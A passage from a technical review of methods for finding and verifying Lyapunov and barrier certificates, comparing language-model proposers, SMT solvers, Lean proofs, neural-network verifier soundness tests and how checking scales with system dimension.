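This is negative at every state with x₁² < 2.59 except the origin. A published Lyapunov function for the same system has eight terms, and both functions are valid on the disc ‖x‖² ≤ 2.2. The simpler function may still certify a smaller region of attraction, but Fu and colleagues do not compare the two regions.

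SLyM's proposer is Qwen3.5-2B, a language model small enough to fine-tune on one consumer graphics card in 7.4 hours. It learned from 30,000 pairs of systems and terms. For each new system, it suggests 50 sets of up to ten terms. The program fits the coefficients at 2,000 states and checks the results. If every set fails, a local search adds, removes or swaps one term at a time.

This local search also supplies training data. Fu and colleagues ran the model on new systems and collected 820 sets of terms that the search found after the model's suggestions had failed. They trained the model further on a mixture that included each of these sets ten times. Unlike expert iteration, this adds systems to the training data that the model could not yet solve.

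Separating terms from coefficients roughly doubled the number of systems solved. On 600 synthetic systems, the language model without fine-tuning solved 64 when it wrote complete formulas and 126 when it chose only the terms. After the first stage of training, it solved 153 and 297, respectively. The transformer of Alfarano and colleagues solved 141 with its own coefficients and 263 when SLyM's program refitted them, so it had often chosen suitable terms but the wrong coefficients. The full SLyM system, with the second training stage and the local search, solved 326.

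### How the test changes the ranking

Fu and colleagues compared seven methods, giving each 300 seconds per system. The table shows how many systems each method solved.

| Method | Synthetic, non-polynomial (200) | Synthetic, polynomial (400) | Control literature (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLC | 34 | 43 | 63 |
| Fossil 2.0 | 49 | 23 | 50 |
| LyZNet | 19 | 9 | 44 |
| findlyap | – | 92 | 51 |
| SOSTOOLS | – | 174 | 68 |
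| Earlier transformer | 60 | 81 | 41 |
| SLyM | 108 | 218 | 92 |

The acceptance test combined SMT and interval checks with dense sampling and numerical searches for violations, and the totals do not separate formally proved candidates from those that passed only numerical screening. The same test applied to all seven methods, so comparing their totals is still informative.

SLyM leads in every column, but the other methods rank differently than in earlier comparisons. In the tests by Alfarano and colleagues, their transformer solved about ten times as many random polynomial systems as findlyap. In the new comparison, it solved slightly fewer than findlyap and less than half as many as SOSTOOLS, which the earlier test on random systems did not include. The new comparison also uses different systems and accepts functions that are valid only on a bounded region. It does not measure how much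 each change affects the results.

The transformer solved more synthetic systems than any of the neural tools but fewer systems from the literature. The synthetic systems come from the same families as its training data. It also learned to write global Lyapunov functions, while many systems in the literature are only locally stable. Zou and colleagues found that it failed on every locally stable system in their tests.

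The sum-of-squares tools reached their synthetic totals within three seconds, so a longer time limit would not have helped them. LyZNet's checks can take far longer than 300 seconds, so the limit may have stopped some of them. The limit does not cover the one-time training of SLyM and the earlier transformer.

SLyM's results also need caution, because its fine-tuning data include systems from the generator that produced the synthetic tests. Fu and colleagues kept the literature systems out of the fine-tuning data, but the pretrained language model may already have seen textbook examples and their solutions. Even without fine-tuning, the model proposed terms that, once their coefficients were fitted, solved 78 of the 109 literature systems, more than SOSTOOLS did. Reordering the coordinates barely changed SLyM's score, which is some evidence against word-for-word recall. If the model did recall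 solutions, its success rate would be a poor guide to its performance on new systems.

### Counterexamples in the prompt

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, prompted general language models for barrier certificates without training them for the task. Their benchmark has 100 systems with one to eight state variables, and 68 of the systems also need a controller. If their program has already solved a similar problem, it includes that solution in the prompt as an example. It tests each proposed certificate B at 5,000 states and sends those that pass to an SMT solver. If the solver rejects B, the next prompt lists the violated conditions and the counterexamples.

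The model then gets up to four refinements, two that change only coefficients and two that may change the terms. If these fail, it starts again with a different kind of function, for up to five rounds in all. With a single prompt and no feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 systems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. The full loop raised these counts to 90 and 46. Of Claude's 90 solutions, 49 passed on the first attempt, with help from the retrieved examples, and the other 41 needed a refinement or a new start.

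The score of 90 partly reflects how easy many of the problems are. In one four-state example, the starting states form a ball of radius 0.3 around the origin, and every state more than 2.5 from the origin is unsafe. The controller has a separate, unlimited input for each state variable. Claude's controller cancels most of the system's only nonlinear term and pulls every coordinate toward zero at a rate of about 3. The certificate, B = 4 − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² − x₄², is zero on a sphere of radius 2, but any radius between 0.3 and 2.5 would also have worked.

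Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of the 100 systems for their own benchmark. They removed 54 as too simple, for example because the controller cancelled the nonlinear terms or some states had little effect on the others. Most of the other 14 removed systems were variants of ones they kept. They kept none of the nine systems with five or more states.

Some acceptances also need scrutiny because a language-model agent chooses the SMT solver and may replace functions such as sine with Taylor polynomials. Without a bound on the approximation error, the solver's answer applies only to the altered formula.

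The ten systems that Taheri and colleagues could not solve combine trigonometric and exponential terms. The model found no valid B for some of them, and the solvers timed out on others.

### LLM2Cert's proposal loop

Cao and colleagues built a more demanding benchmark, DynaCertBench, with 105 problems. They reduced 233 published entries to 80 distinct systems, then added 11 harder variants and 14 new systems with five to ten states. The problems cover stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety. A solution to each problem must satisfy the exact conditions of the corresponding theorem.

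In the LLM2Cert system, GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a formula for the certificate and, where necessary, a controller. The system tests the proposal at 5,000 states, then sends the proof obligations to SMT solvers or to Lean, where the same model writes the proofs. If a candidate fails, the next prompt includes the resulting counterexample or error message. The model can propose up to five candidates within 40 minutes.

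The model cannot change the problem to avoid a counterexample. In a stability problem, for example, it must change V or the controller rather than shrink the domain. In a region-of-attraction problem, it may change the level c, but the sublevel set must still contain all the required starting states.

The table shows how many problems each configuration verified.

| Configuration | Literature (80) | Variants (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
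|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full system | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The system did better without feedback than with feedback and only SMT solvers because the "no feedback" runs could use Lean as well as SMT solvers. Cao and colleagues did not run a separate experiment without feedback, but counted the full system's successful runs that had needed none. The SMT-only configuration could revise its candidates but could not prove an obligation that the solvers left undecided. Even with 15 minutes for each obligation, SMT solvers alone could confirm only 59 of the full system's 81 certificates. Four of the six problems that separate the two rows are in the new set, whose non-polynomial systems are especially hard for these solvers.

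The difference between 63 and 81 also overstates how much counterexamples help the model find certificates. Feedback includes Lean error messages and formatting errors, so in some of the 18 additional successes the model repaired the proof without changing the certificate. In one published run, the parser rejected "B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²" because it accepts only the right-hand side, and the model resubmitted the same function in the correct form.

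Cao and colleagues describe the SMT-only configuration as equivalent to BarrierBench's setup. With a newer model, this configuration verified 54 percent of DynaCertBench, while the BarrierBench loop solved 90 percent of its own benchmark. The tasks and time limits also differ, but the gap shows that a success rate means little without a description of the test set. The full LLM2Cert system, however, verified eight of the ten systems that BarrierBench had left unsolved.

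Cao and colleagues also ran five earlier tools, each on the problems it supports, with the same 40-minute limit. Of the 51 problems covered, the earlier tools together solved 19 under their own conditions, which are sometimes weaker, and LLM2Cert solved 40 under the exact conditions ("What an accepted certificate proves" covers the strict recheck). The earlier tools solved two problems that LLM2Cert did not.

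LLM2Cert left 24 problems unresolved. In six, time ran out before the program had a readable candidate. The other 18 reached Lean, where most timed out. The checks confirmed a violated obligation in only three of the 24, so many of the remaining candidates may be valid but unproven certificates.

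## What an accepted certificate proves

Researchers describe a certificate as "verified" on the strength of at least four different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What a reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate passed at sampled states | No violation at those states | That no violation lies between them |
| A solver decided relaxed obligations | A weaker claim, such as decrease outside a small ball | The solver, and the argument that the difference is harmless |
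| A solver decided the strict obligations | The theorem's exact conditions at every state | The solver's code and arithmetic |
| A proof assistant checked a proof of the strict obligations | The same exact conditions | A small kernel, and the wording of the theorem |

Different checks can give different results for the same invalid candidate. One example is V = x² for the system ẋ = 10⁻⁸x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1. The Lie derivative, 2·10⁻⁸x² − 2x⁴, is positive at every nonzero state within 0.0001 of the origin, so the origin is unstable and nearby trajectories move toward 0.0001 or −0.0001. A test at 5,000 random states misses that region about 61 percent of the time. A dReal check that leaves out |x| < 0.05, as Zou and colleagues do, accepts V if δ is small enough, but this proves only that trajectories come within 0.05 of the origin. A floating-point sum-of-squares solver may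 also accept V, because the only Gram matrix of −L_f V has eigenvalues 2 and −2·10⁻⁸, and rounding error can easily hide the negative one. Z3 uses exact arithmetic and can find a counterexample such as x = 0.00005. In Lean, the claim that the Lie derivative is negative at every nonzero state cannot be proved because it is false.

### Rechecking earlier tools

To measure how much the choice of conditions matters, Cao and colleagues rechecked each certificate that five earlier tools had produced on DynaCertBench against the exact conditions. The tools were a polynomial method that uses Z3 to propose and check certificates, Fossil 2.0, the linear-bound method of Vertovec and colleagues, the reinforcement learner of Zou and colleagues, and SynNLF, which trains a polynomial network and checks it with a sum-of-squares solver.

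| Tool | Problems | Verified under its own conditions | Still verified under strict conditions | LLM2Cert, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 synthesis | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
| Fossil 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| SynNLF | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

Of the eight certificates that did not survive, four were only δ-satisfiable and four came from SynNLF. The relaxations look small. Fossil's published Lyapunov example leaves out a ball of radius 0.01 around the origin, where the decrease tends to zero, and its released code runs dReal with δ = 0.00001. SynNLF uses a floating-point solver and shifts the derivative condition by 0.0005. All four certificates from the linear-bound method survived, which fits the earlier observation that barrier conditions can hold with some margin everywhere.

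Eleven of the 19 certificates have a strict proof, but the recheck does not show that the other eight are false. Once the check includes the origin, dReal tends to return "δ-satisfiable" even for valid Lyapunov functions. A sum-of-squares test can also fail on a valid polynomial, and Cao and colleagues treat indecisive numerical results as inconclusive. They rechecked the earlier tools' certificates only with SMT solvers, linear bounds and sum-of-squares solvers, whereas LLM2Cert's own certificates could be checked in Lean as well.

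The first column of results needs more caution than the second. The 40-minute limit may have hurt the reinforcement learner's results, and settings probably matter too. Fossil verified only 8 of 49 problems here, but it verified nearly half of the literature systems in the comparison by Fu and colleagues, which had a much shorter time limit. The two comparisons also used different test sets and acceptance rules.

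The recheck comes from the developers of a competing system, LLM2Cert. This conflict of interest is milder because Alessandro Abate, a senior author of LLM2Cert, also co-wrote the Z3 method, Fossil and the linear-bound method. Three of the eight lost certificates came from Fossil and the other five from outside groups.

### A cosine on an unbounded domain

The control example from the first section shows where solvers stop and a proof assistant takes over. The candidate is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), and the domain is the whole plane. SMT solvers settle three of the four obligations:

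- The inputs stay between −1 and 1. The solver cvc5 proves this, and in fact neither input ever exceeds ½ in size.
- B is non-negative on the starting disc of radius 0.6. Z3 proves it, and the smallest value is 0.64.
- B is negative on the unsafe disc around (2, 2). Z3 proves this too. The disc comes no closer to the origin than about 1.83, so B is at most about −2.3 there.

The remaining condition to prove is that B increases wherever B = 0. The vector field contains cos x₁, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal supports cosines but requires finite bounds on every variable, and the plane is unbounded. That leaves cvc5, which timed out after 30 seconds.

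LLM2Cert then passed the obligation to Lean, where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proof. The Lie derivative is

L_f B = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + q·x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂²,

with q = −7/5 + x₁²/5. On the circle B = 0, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so each square is at most 1. The first two terms are then at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The size of q is at most 7/5 and the size of x₁x₂ is at most ½, so the third term is at least −7/10. The last term is never negative. Hence L_f B ≥ 1 − 7/10 = 3/10.

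Lean accepted the model's third attempt. The first cited a lemma under an incomplete name and the second applied a lemma with the wrong syntax, and Lean's error messages identified both faults. The accepted proof uses the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − x²/2, whose right-hand side is a Taylor polynomial. BarrierBench had also used Taylor polynomials on an earlier version of this system. In the Lean proof, replacing cos x with the polynomial is safe because a theorem establishes the inequality.

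An SMT solver could have settled this obligation if limits on the variables had been added. The circle lies inside the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, so adding those limits excludes no relevant state and makes dReal applicable. Since the margin of 0.3 is far larger than LLM2Cert's δ of 0.001, dReal would have to return "unsatisfiable" rather than "δ-satisfiable". But someone has to justify the added limits, and the solver would not detect an error in that step. In Lean, the same step is part of the proof, so the kernel checks it.

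### How Lean checks a proof

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, works only on finished proofs. Larger programs called tactics help find the steps. For example, the tactic that finished the argument above searches for combinations of known inequalities. The tactics and the language model don't need to be reliable, because the kernel rejects faulty steps. An SMT solver's "unsatisfiable" result, by contrast, usually depends on the correctness of the entire search.

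LLM2Cert also guards against proofs of the wrong statement. The model may write only the body of a proof, while the theorem, the candidate and the system stay fixed. The program rejects any proof that contains Lean's placeholder for a missing argument or that assumes an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

### SMT solvers and Lean on the same certificates

Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker on the 81 certificates the full system had verified, allowing 15 minutes per obligation. Times are averages over the certificates each strategy verified.

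| Strategy | Polynomial (41) | Time | Non-polynomial (40) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 1.7 s | 18 | 8.3 s |
| Lean only | 30 | 512 s | 34 | 638 s |
| Full system | 41 | 2.5 s | 40 | 239 s |

The perfect SMT score on polynomial systems is partly a result of how the certificates were chosen. In the full run, no polynomial certificate needed Lean for any obligation, so all 41 entered the comparison because SMT solvers had already verified them. The score therefore excludes any polynomial candidates on which the solvers fail. Lean's score of 30 out of 41 is more informative because it shows that a language model often fails to find a proof within 15 minutes, even when the claim is true and a solver can confirm it in seconds.

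On non-polynomial systems, Lean verified 21 certificates that the SMT solvers could not, and the solvers verified five that Lean could not. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation added only one certificate.

One certificate passed in the full run but not in the rerun. It needed a proof that V grows without bound, a condition that LLM2Cert cannot express as an SMT query. The model found a Lean proof in the full run but failed to find one in the rerun. Proof search can therefore give different results from run to run, although a proof, once found, can be rechecked at any time.

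The 81 certificates have 296 obligations in total. In the full run, SMT solvers proved 253 and Lean proved 43, so most of what LLM2Cert verified still depends on the solvers being correct. The run that used only Lean avoided this dependence and produced complete Lean proofs of every obligation for 64 certificates.

Most of the difficult obligations concern how the system's state changes over time. Cao and colleagues calculated that if every obligation went to an SMT solver first, 26 would remain for Lean. Twenty of these concern the decrease of V or the flow across a barrier, or the equivalent discrete-time condition. The solvers settled every obligation about positivity, input limits or the starting set.

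Lean's error messages account for much of the model's success. Cao and colleagues had the model retry 26 obligations on which its first proof had failed. It repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given the compiler's raw output, and 21 when given a sorted version of that output that also listed relevant lemmas.

### Proving the wrong theorem

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem matches what its users intended to prove. In LLM2Cert, ordinary code translates the problem and the candidate into solver queries and Lean statements, and an error in that code could lead to a correct proof of a different statement. The incorrect exclusion in Wu and colleagues' code passed a solver and would have passed a kernel too.

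DynaCertBench has a flaw of this sort in three stability problems taken from earlier work, whose domains include only states with non-negative coordinates. The origin lies on the edge of each domain, but the theorem requires the domain to contain a neighbourhood of the origin. One of the three is the system from "Training a neural Lyapunov function on counterexamples" whose trajectories leave the domain, though its linear part shows that the origin is stable.

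### Planted counterexamples

Solvers and neural network verifiers are large programs, and they contain bugs. These bugs are hard to find because a false "verified" looks like a success, particularly on a hard problem where no other tool gives an answer. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known answers. They trained 26 image-classifier-style networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere nearby, so a verifier that reports "verified" on one of these problems is wrong. A strong gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found none of the planted counterexamples.

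In one test, three of four neural network verifiers accepted false claims for which counterexamples had been planted. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both accepted all ten such claims about two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both verifiers compute bounds with the same library, which handled average pooling correctly only when the windows didn't overlap. The library's developers have since fixed the error. A 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, accepted 29 of 30 such claims about three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in its interaction with an external optimizer, but nobody has established the cause.

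Comparing verifiers can give false confidence if they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed and were both wrong because they shared the code that contained the pooling bug.

α,β-CROWN also checked many of the neural controllers described earlier. Those are small networks without pooling layers, so this bug is no reason to doubt them. No verifier made a false claim on the benchmark's fully connected networks either. But the benchmark tests only classification, so it does not exercise the code that bounds Lie derivatives or a system's equations of motion.

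Passing the benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark revealed it. On four networks, they had to shrink the computed bounds by 26 to 50 percent before either verifier wrongly certified a property that had a planted counterexample. When they instead made the verifiers skip subproblems at random, the benchmark revealed the error only once 38 to 45 percent were skipped.

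### Rounding in the checker and in the network

Floating-point arithmetic causes two problems. First, the checker's rounding can produce a false proof about the exact function, as with the Gram matrix at the start of this section. Interval methods avoid this by rounding every bound outward, and an exact rational sum-of-squares proof avoids it by not rounding at all. Second, the computer that runs the network also rounds, so a correct proof about the exact network may not apply to the one in use.

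*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums whose value depends on the order of addition to demonstrate the second problem. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Computing 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The output of a neuron with such weights can therefore depend on the hardware and software it runs on.

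They added neurons of this kind to a classifier of handwritten digits, so that certain sums switched it to wrong answers. In one case, processing ten images at a time instead of one raised accuracy from 0.11 to 98.11 percent on the same graphics processor and software. They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and all detected the hidden behaviour in the easiest network. None detected it in the network that reacts to a change of numerical precision, or in the hardest of those that react to the order of addition. That last network, however, did not show the behaviour in any of the eight environments they tried.

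An attacker designed these networks, so the results do not measure how often rounding invalidates a certificate made in good faith. If a certificate has a margin, a small enough bound on the rounding error proves that it still holds. In the cosine example, if rounding changes each input by at most 10⁻⁶, the Lie derivative on the circle changes by less than 3·10⁻⁶. The margin is 0.3, so the barrier still holds.

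A Lyapunov function has no such margin at the equilibrium. If the exact closed loop is ẋ = −x and rounding adds an error of up to 10⁻⁶, V = x² provably decreases only where |x| > 10⁻⁶. The computer-controlled system therefore converges to a tiny interval, and perhaps never to the origin itself. This weakens the practical case for insisting on strict conditions at the origin, even though a strict proof remains the only kind that supports the word "stable" for the equations as written. (Whether those equations describe the machine is a separate question, which "The case for an untrusted prover with a sound verifier" takes up.)

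Szász and colleagues show what a verifier would need to solve the problem, though they do not offer one. If the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule are fixed and known, interval arithmetic that follows the same order gives correct bounds on the deployed output. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has bounded rounding errors, is another option. Both are realistic for a small controller on a dedicated chip, but much less so for a network spread across a graphics processor.

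### Checking the checker

One remedy is to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Zhou and colleagues cite 2022 work by Isac and others on verifiers that produce such a proof for every "verified" answer, and note that the approach is tied to a particular verifier. For the two-neuron network N from the section on neural checkers, the proof could list the cut at x = 0 and a linear lower bound for each half, 0.1 on the left and 0.6 on the right. A short program using exact fractions could confirm that the halves cover the interval and that both bounds are valid. This check would not depend on how the verifier chose the cut or whether its search code contained bugs.

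Another remedy is to prove the checker correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) does this for a program that certifies classifications. The program computes a number L for each pair of classes, such that moving the input a distance ε changes the difference between the two scores by at most εL. If the winning class leads every other class by more than the εL for that pair, every input within ε gets the same classification.

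L comes from multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a vector. This is simple mathematics, yet an existing program by Leino and colleagues that uses the same idea had three exploitable flaws:

- A bug made L far too small for networks with small weights. For one altered network, the program reported that 98.42 percent of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of them.
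- The program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at every distance ε.
- With extremely small weights, rounding could turn L into zero, which makes every classification look robust.

The older program also estimated the stretch of each layer with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and so can give an L that is too small even if the code has no bugs. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with an algorithm that gives a guaranteed upper bound. They wrote their version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and computed with exact fractions. Dafny proves that the code meets its specification, but it relies on an SMT solver rather than a small kernel, and the proof does not cover some floating-point issues.

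Tobler and colleagues estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which is why they chose such a simple certifier. Nobody has yet proved a verifier as large as α,β-CROWN correct. Checking the proofs that such a verifier produces is more practical, because only the small proof checker then needs to be correct.

Researchers are also formalizing control theory in proof assistants. Cao and colleagues mention a 2018 proof in Rocq about an inverted-pendulum controller and a 2025 method by Devadze, Magron and Streif that checks exact sum-of-squares Lyapunov certificates in Minlog. In 2026, Doll and Shames formalized general stability theory in Lean. TorchLean, by George and colleagues in the same year, defines in Lean what a neural network computes and provides checked bounds for learned controllers. LLM2Cert's Lean proofs concern short formulas, whereas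 a neural V or controller may contain hundreds of neurons. Checked bounds like TorchLean's could allow a kernel to check proofs about such networks without a language model having to write out the argument neuron by neuron.

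## Where the method stops scaling

Most of the certified systems described so far have fewer than ten state variables. A run on a larger system can fail for three reasons: the chosen class of functions contains no valid certificate, the proposer misses one that exists, or the checker runs out of time or memory on a valid candidate. Each needs a different remedy, but the user often sees only a timeout and can't tell which reason applies.

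### Telling the failures apart

Only a proof can show that a class contains no certificate. One such proof shows that the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y has no polynomial certificate. The system has only two variables, so this kind of failure need not come from high dimension. A solver can sometimes supply the proof. Liu and Fitzsimmons use Z3 to search for coefficients that satisfy the obligations at every state rather than at samples. If Z3 proves that there are none, no V of the chosen form is a certificate. In their tests, this procedure solved the systems with two and three states but not those with four and six.

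If a search finds no certificate but another method finds one of the same form, the search has clearly failed. Running time can also show that the search is the bottleneck. For the ten-state system of Zou and colleagues, finding V took almost 18 hours, while checking it took two milliseconds.

If one checker fails to verify a candidate that another accepts, the problem is clearly the check and not the candidate. For example, dReal timed out on two tanh networks that Vertovec and colleagues verified with linear bounds, so both networks were valid. For most failures, there is no such evidence, and many of the candidates that LLM2Cert left unresolved may be valid.

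### How the work grows with dimension

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the Gram matrix has C(n + d, d) rows, one for each monomial of degree at most d. Its entries must satisfy C(n + 2d, 2d) linear equations, one for each coefficient. The table gives both numbers for degree six, along with the number of boxes in a uniform grid with 20 cells per axis.

| States | Gram matrix rows | Linear equations | Boxes |
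|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 28 | 400 |
| 5 | 56 | 462 | 3.2 million |
| 6 | 84 | 924 | 64 million |
| 10 | 286 | 8,008 | 10¹³ |
| 20 | 1,771 | 230,230 | 10²⁶ |

With the degree fixed, the Gram matrix grows only polynomially with the number of states. Memory is the tighter limit, because interior-point solvers typically store a dense matrix with a row and a column for every equation. At degree six, that matrix takes about half a gigabyte for ten states and more than 400 gigabytes for twenty. Raising the degree also enlarges the Gram matrix. With ten states, it grows from 286 rows at degree six to 8,008 at degree twelve. Proving a claim about a region requires another Gram matrix for each SOS multiplier.

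The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension. A verifier that checks a million boxes per second would take about a minute to cover the grid in six dimensions and about four months in ten.

### When adaptive splitting avoids the full grid

Branch and bound splits a box only if the bounds on it are inconclusive, so it can leave large boxes unsplit wherever the obligations hold with a wide margin. How much computation this avoids depends on where the margin is small.

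Suppose the margin vanishes only at the equilibrium, and the bounds are conclusive on any box no wider than its max-norm distance from the equilibrium. In n dimensions, the verifier can cover the region between the cubes of half-width 1 and ½ around the equilibrium with 4ⁿ − 2ⁿ boxes of side ½. Each layer further in needs the same number of boxes at half the size, and ten layers reach a cube of half-width 1/1024. In two dimensions this takes 120 boxes, whereas a uniform grid of the smallest boxes would need 4.2 million. In ten dimensions it takes about 10 million instead of 10³³, but in twenty dimensions each layer needs about a trillion. Adaptive splitting avoids most of the very small boxes, but the total still grows exponentially with n.

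Adaptive splitting saves less for a barrier certificate, because the verifier has to cover the whole surface B = 0 with small cells, and that surface has n − 1 dimensions when the state has n. At 20 cells per axis, a flat surface across the domain passes through 3.2 million cells in six dimensions and 5 × 10¹¹ in ten. The saving is much larger if only a few coordinates affect the conditions being checked, since the verifier can leave the others unsplit.

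The number of boxes rises quickly in practice. In the quadrotor results of Shi and colleagues, training on the six-state quadrotor produced 29 million boxes, and the final check of the eight-dimensional lidar version used 2.7 billion. Uniform grids of those sizes would have about 17 and 15 cells per axis, respectively. Shi and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN splits the state space here, rather than the signs of neurons, because the systems have few dimensions. Splitting on neurons would make the amount of computation depend on the network instead of the dimension, but it would not tighten the bounds on the sines in a quadrotor's equations.

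### What the hardness theorems cover

Ahmadi proved in 2012 that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether the origin is asymptotically stable when every term of the vector field has degree three and the coefficients are rational. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the coefficients are small integers. The number of variables is part of the input, so it can be arbitrarily large. Ahmadi and Parrilo's 2013 paper on polynomial differential equations also contains the result.

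The proof starts from a polynomial p whose terms all have degree four. Deciding whether p is positive away from the origin is already NP-hard. The system ẋ = −∇p has only cubic terms, and p changes along its trajectories at the rate −‖∇p‖². There are three cases:

- If p is positive away from the origin, it is a strict Lyapunov function. Its gradient is nonzero there because x · ∇p = 4p.
- If p is negative at some state, it can only fall further along the trajectory from that state, so the trajectory never converges to the origin, where p is zero.
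- If p is never negative but is zero at some other state, that state is a minimum of p. The gradient vanishes there, so the state is a second equilibrium.

The system is therefore asymptotically stable exactly when p is positive away from the origin. For these systems, V = p is the obvious candidate, and it clearly never increases along trajectories. The only hard step is checking that V is positive, so even a perfect proposer would not help.

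The theorem concerns the worst case over an entire class, and it rules out a fast algorithm for that class only if P ≠ NP. Some large systems are still easy to check. For example, if p = a₁x₁⁴ + … + aₙxₙ⁴, checking the signs of the n coefficients is enough at any dimension. The October 2026 claim that stability is undecidable for homogeneous systems also concerns the whole class, so it would not rule out an algorithm for systems with more structure.

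### The largest certified systems

The table lists the largest certified system in the experiments for each method.

| Method and source | States | Certificate | What the check covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone networks, Alavi and colleagues | 13,659 | Monotone network B with a neural controller | Corners of boxes, assuming monotone dynamics |
| Mixed-integer programming, Dai and colleagues | 12 | ReLU network V | A network that approximates the dynamics |
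| Reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues | 10 | Sum of ten squares | All but a ball of radius 0.05, with dReal |
| LLM2Cert, Cao and colleagues | 5 to 10 | Short formulas | Strict obligations, with SMT solvers and Lean |
| Set-based training, Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 9 | One linear layer | Barrier conditions, with bounds computed in training |
| Certified training, Shi and colleagues | 8 | V with a small neural controller and observer | Discrete-time decrease, with α,β-CROWN |
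| Sum of squares (PRoTECT), run by Kranzlmüller and colleagues | At least 8 | Polynomial B | Sum-of-squares conditions, with a numerical solver |
| Symbolic reduction, Liu and Fitzsimmons | 6 | Polynomial V | Strict global conditions, with an SMT solver |
| Region-by-region check, Ren and colleagues | 6 | ReLU network B, up to 24 neurons | Every linear region on the surface, with dReal |
| Linear bounds, Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | Tanh network B, at least 128 neurons | Control barrier condition inside a box |

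The range for LLM2Cert covers the eight new systems it verified. The number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. The nine-state barrier is linear and the ten-state Lyapunov function is the sum of the squared coordinates, but the four-state barrier is a nonlinear network.

The benchmarks also contain few distinct large systems. Cao and colleagues collected 233 published entries, of which 29 had at least five states. Only seven of these remained after they removed duplicates, close variants and out-of-scope problems, and three of the seven are polynomial. They then added others, bringing the final benchmark to 25 systems of this size. Cao and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks reflect what solvers can handle rather than what engineers need. A high success rate on an older collection is therefore weak evidence that a method works on large systems.

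### Shorter formulas

A short formula is quick to check because the solver has few operations to bound. For neural candidates, Zou and colleagues put the practical limits at about 30 neurons for SMT solvers, 200 for mixed-integer solvers, and three layers of 16 neurons for α,β-CROWN. These limits vary a lot between problems. In tests by Vertovec and colleagues, the SMT solver dReal verified two of the networks, each with 128 hidden neurons.

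Keeping the formula short makes it easier to check but does not make the search easy. Even x₁² + … + xₙ² takes 4n − 1 symbols in prefix notation. If the available symbols are the n variables and the operators +, −, ×, sin and cos, there are about 800,000 sequences of that length for two states and about 7 × 10⁴⁵ for ten. Most of these are not valid formulas, but for ten states there are still far too many valid ones to list. Zou and colleagues report that genetic programming has great difficulty in high dimensions without good starting formulas from the transformer. The approach assumes that a short certificate exists and that the reward guides the search toward it.

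### Symbolic reduction

Symbolic reduction makes the search easier by eliminating unknown coefficients before it begins. If a polynomial is never positive, its highest-degree terms must have even degree. Otherwise, they would dominate far from the origin and have opposite signs at the two ends of some line through it. The lowest-degree terms must also have even degree, because they dominate near the origin. Liu and Fitzsimmons apply these rules to L_f V, along with similar rules for single variables, and set the coefficients of forbidden terms to zero.

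The largest system in their synthesis tests shows why exact relations matter:

ẋ₁ = −x₁³ + 4x₂³ − 6x₃x₄,  ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ + x₅³,
ẋ₃ = x₁x₄ − x₃ + x₄x₆,  ẋ₄ = x₁x₃ + x₃x₆ − x₄³,
ẋ₅ = −2x₂³ − x₅ + x₆,  ẋ₆ = −3x₃x₄ − x₅³ − x₆.

Consider candidates of the form V = ax₁² + bx₂⁴ + cx₃² + dx₄² + ex₅⁴ + gx₆². Their Lie derivative contains the terms

(4b − 8e)x₂³x₅³,  2(c + d − 3g)x₃x₄x₆,  (4e − 2g)x₅³x₆.

Each of these can outgrow the negative terms far from the origin, and each changes sign with one of its variables. V is therefore valid only if b = 2e, c + d = 3g and g = 2e exactly. One solution is

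V = 2x₁² + 4x₂⁴ + x₃² + 11x₄² + 2x₅⁴ + 4x₆²,

for which all the mixed terms cancel and

L_f V = −4x₁⁴ − 16x₂⁴ − 2x₃² − 22x₄⁴ − 8x₅⁴ − 8x₆².

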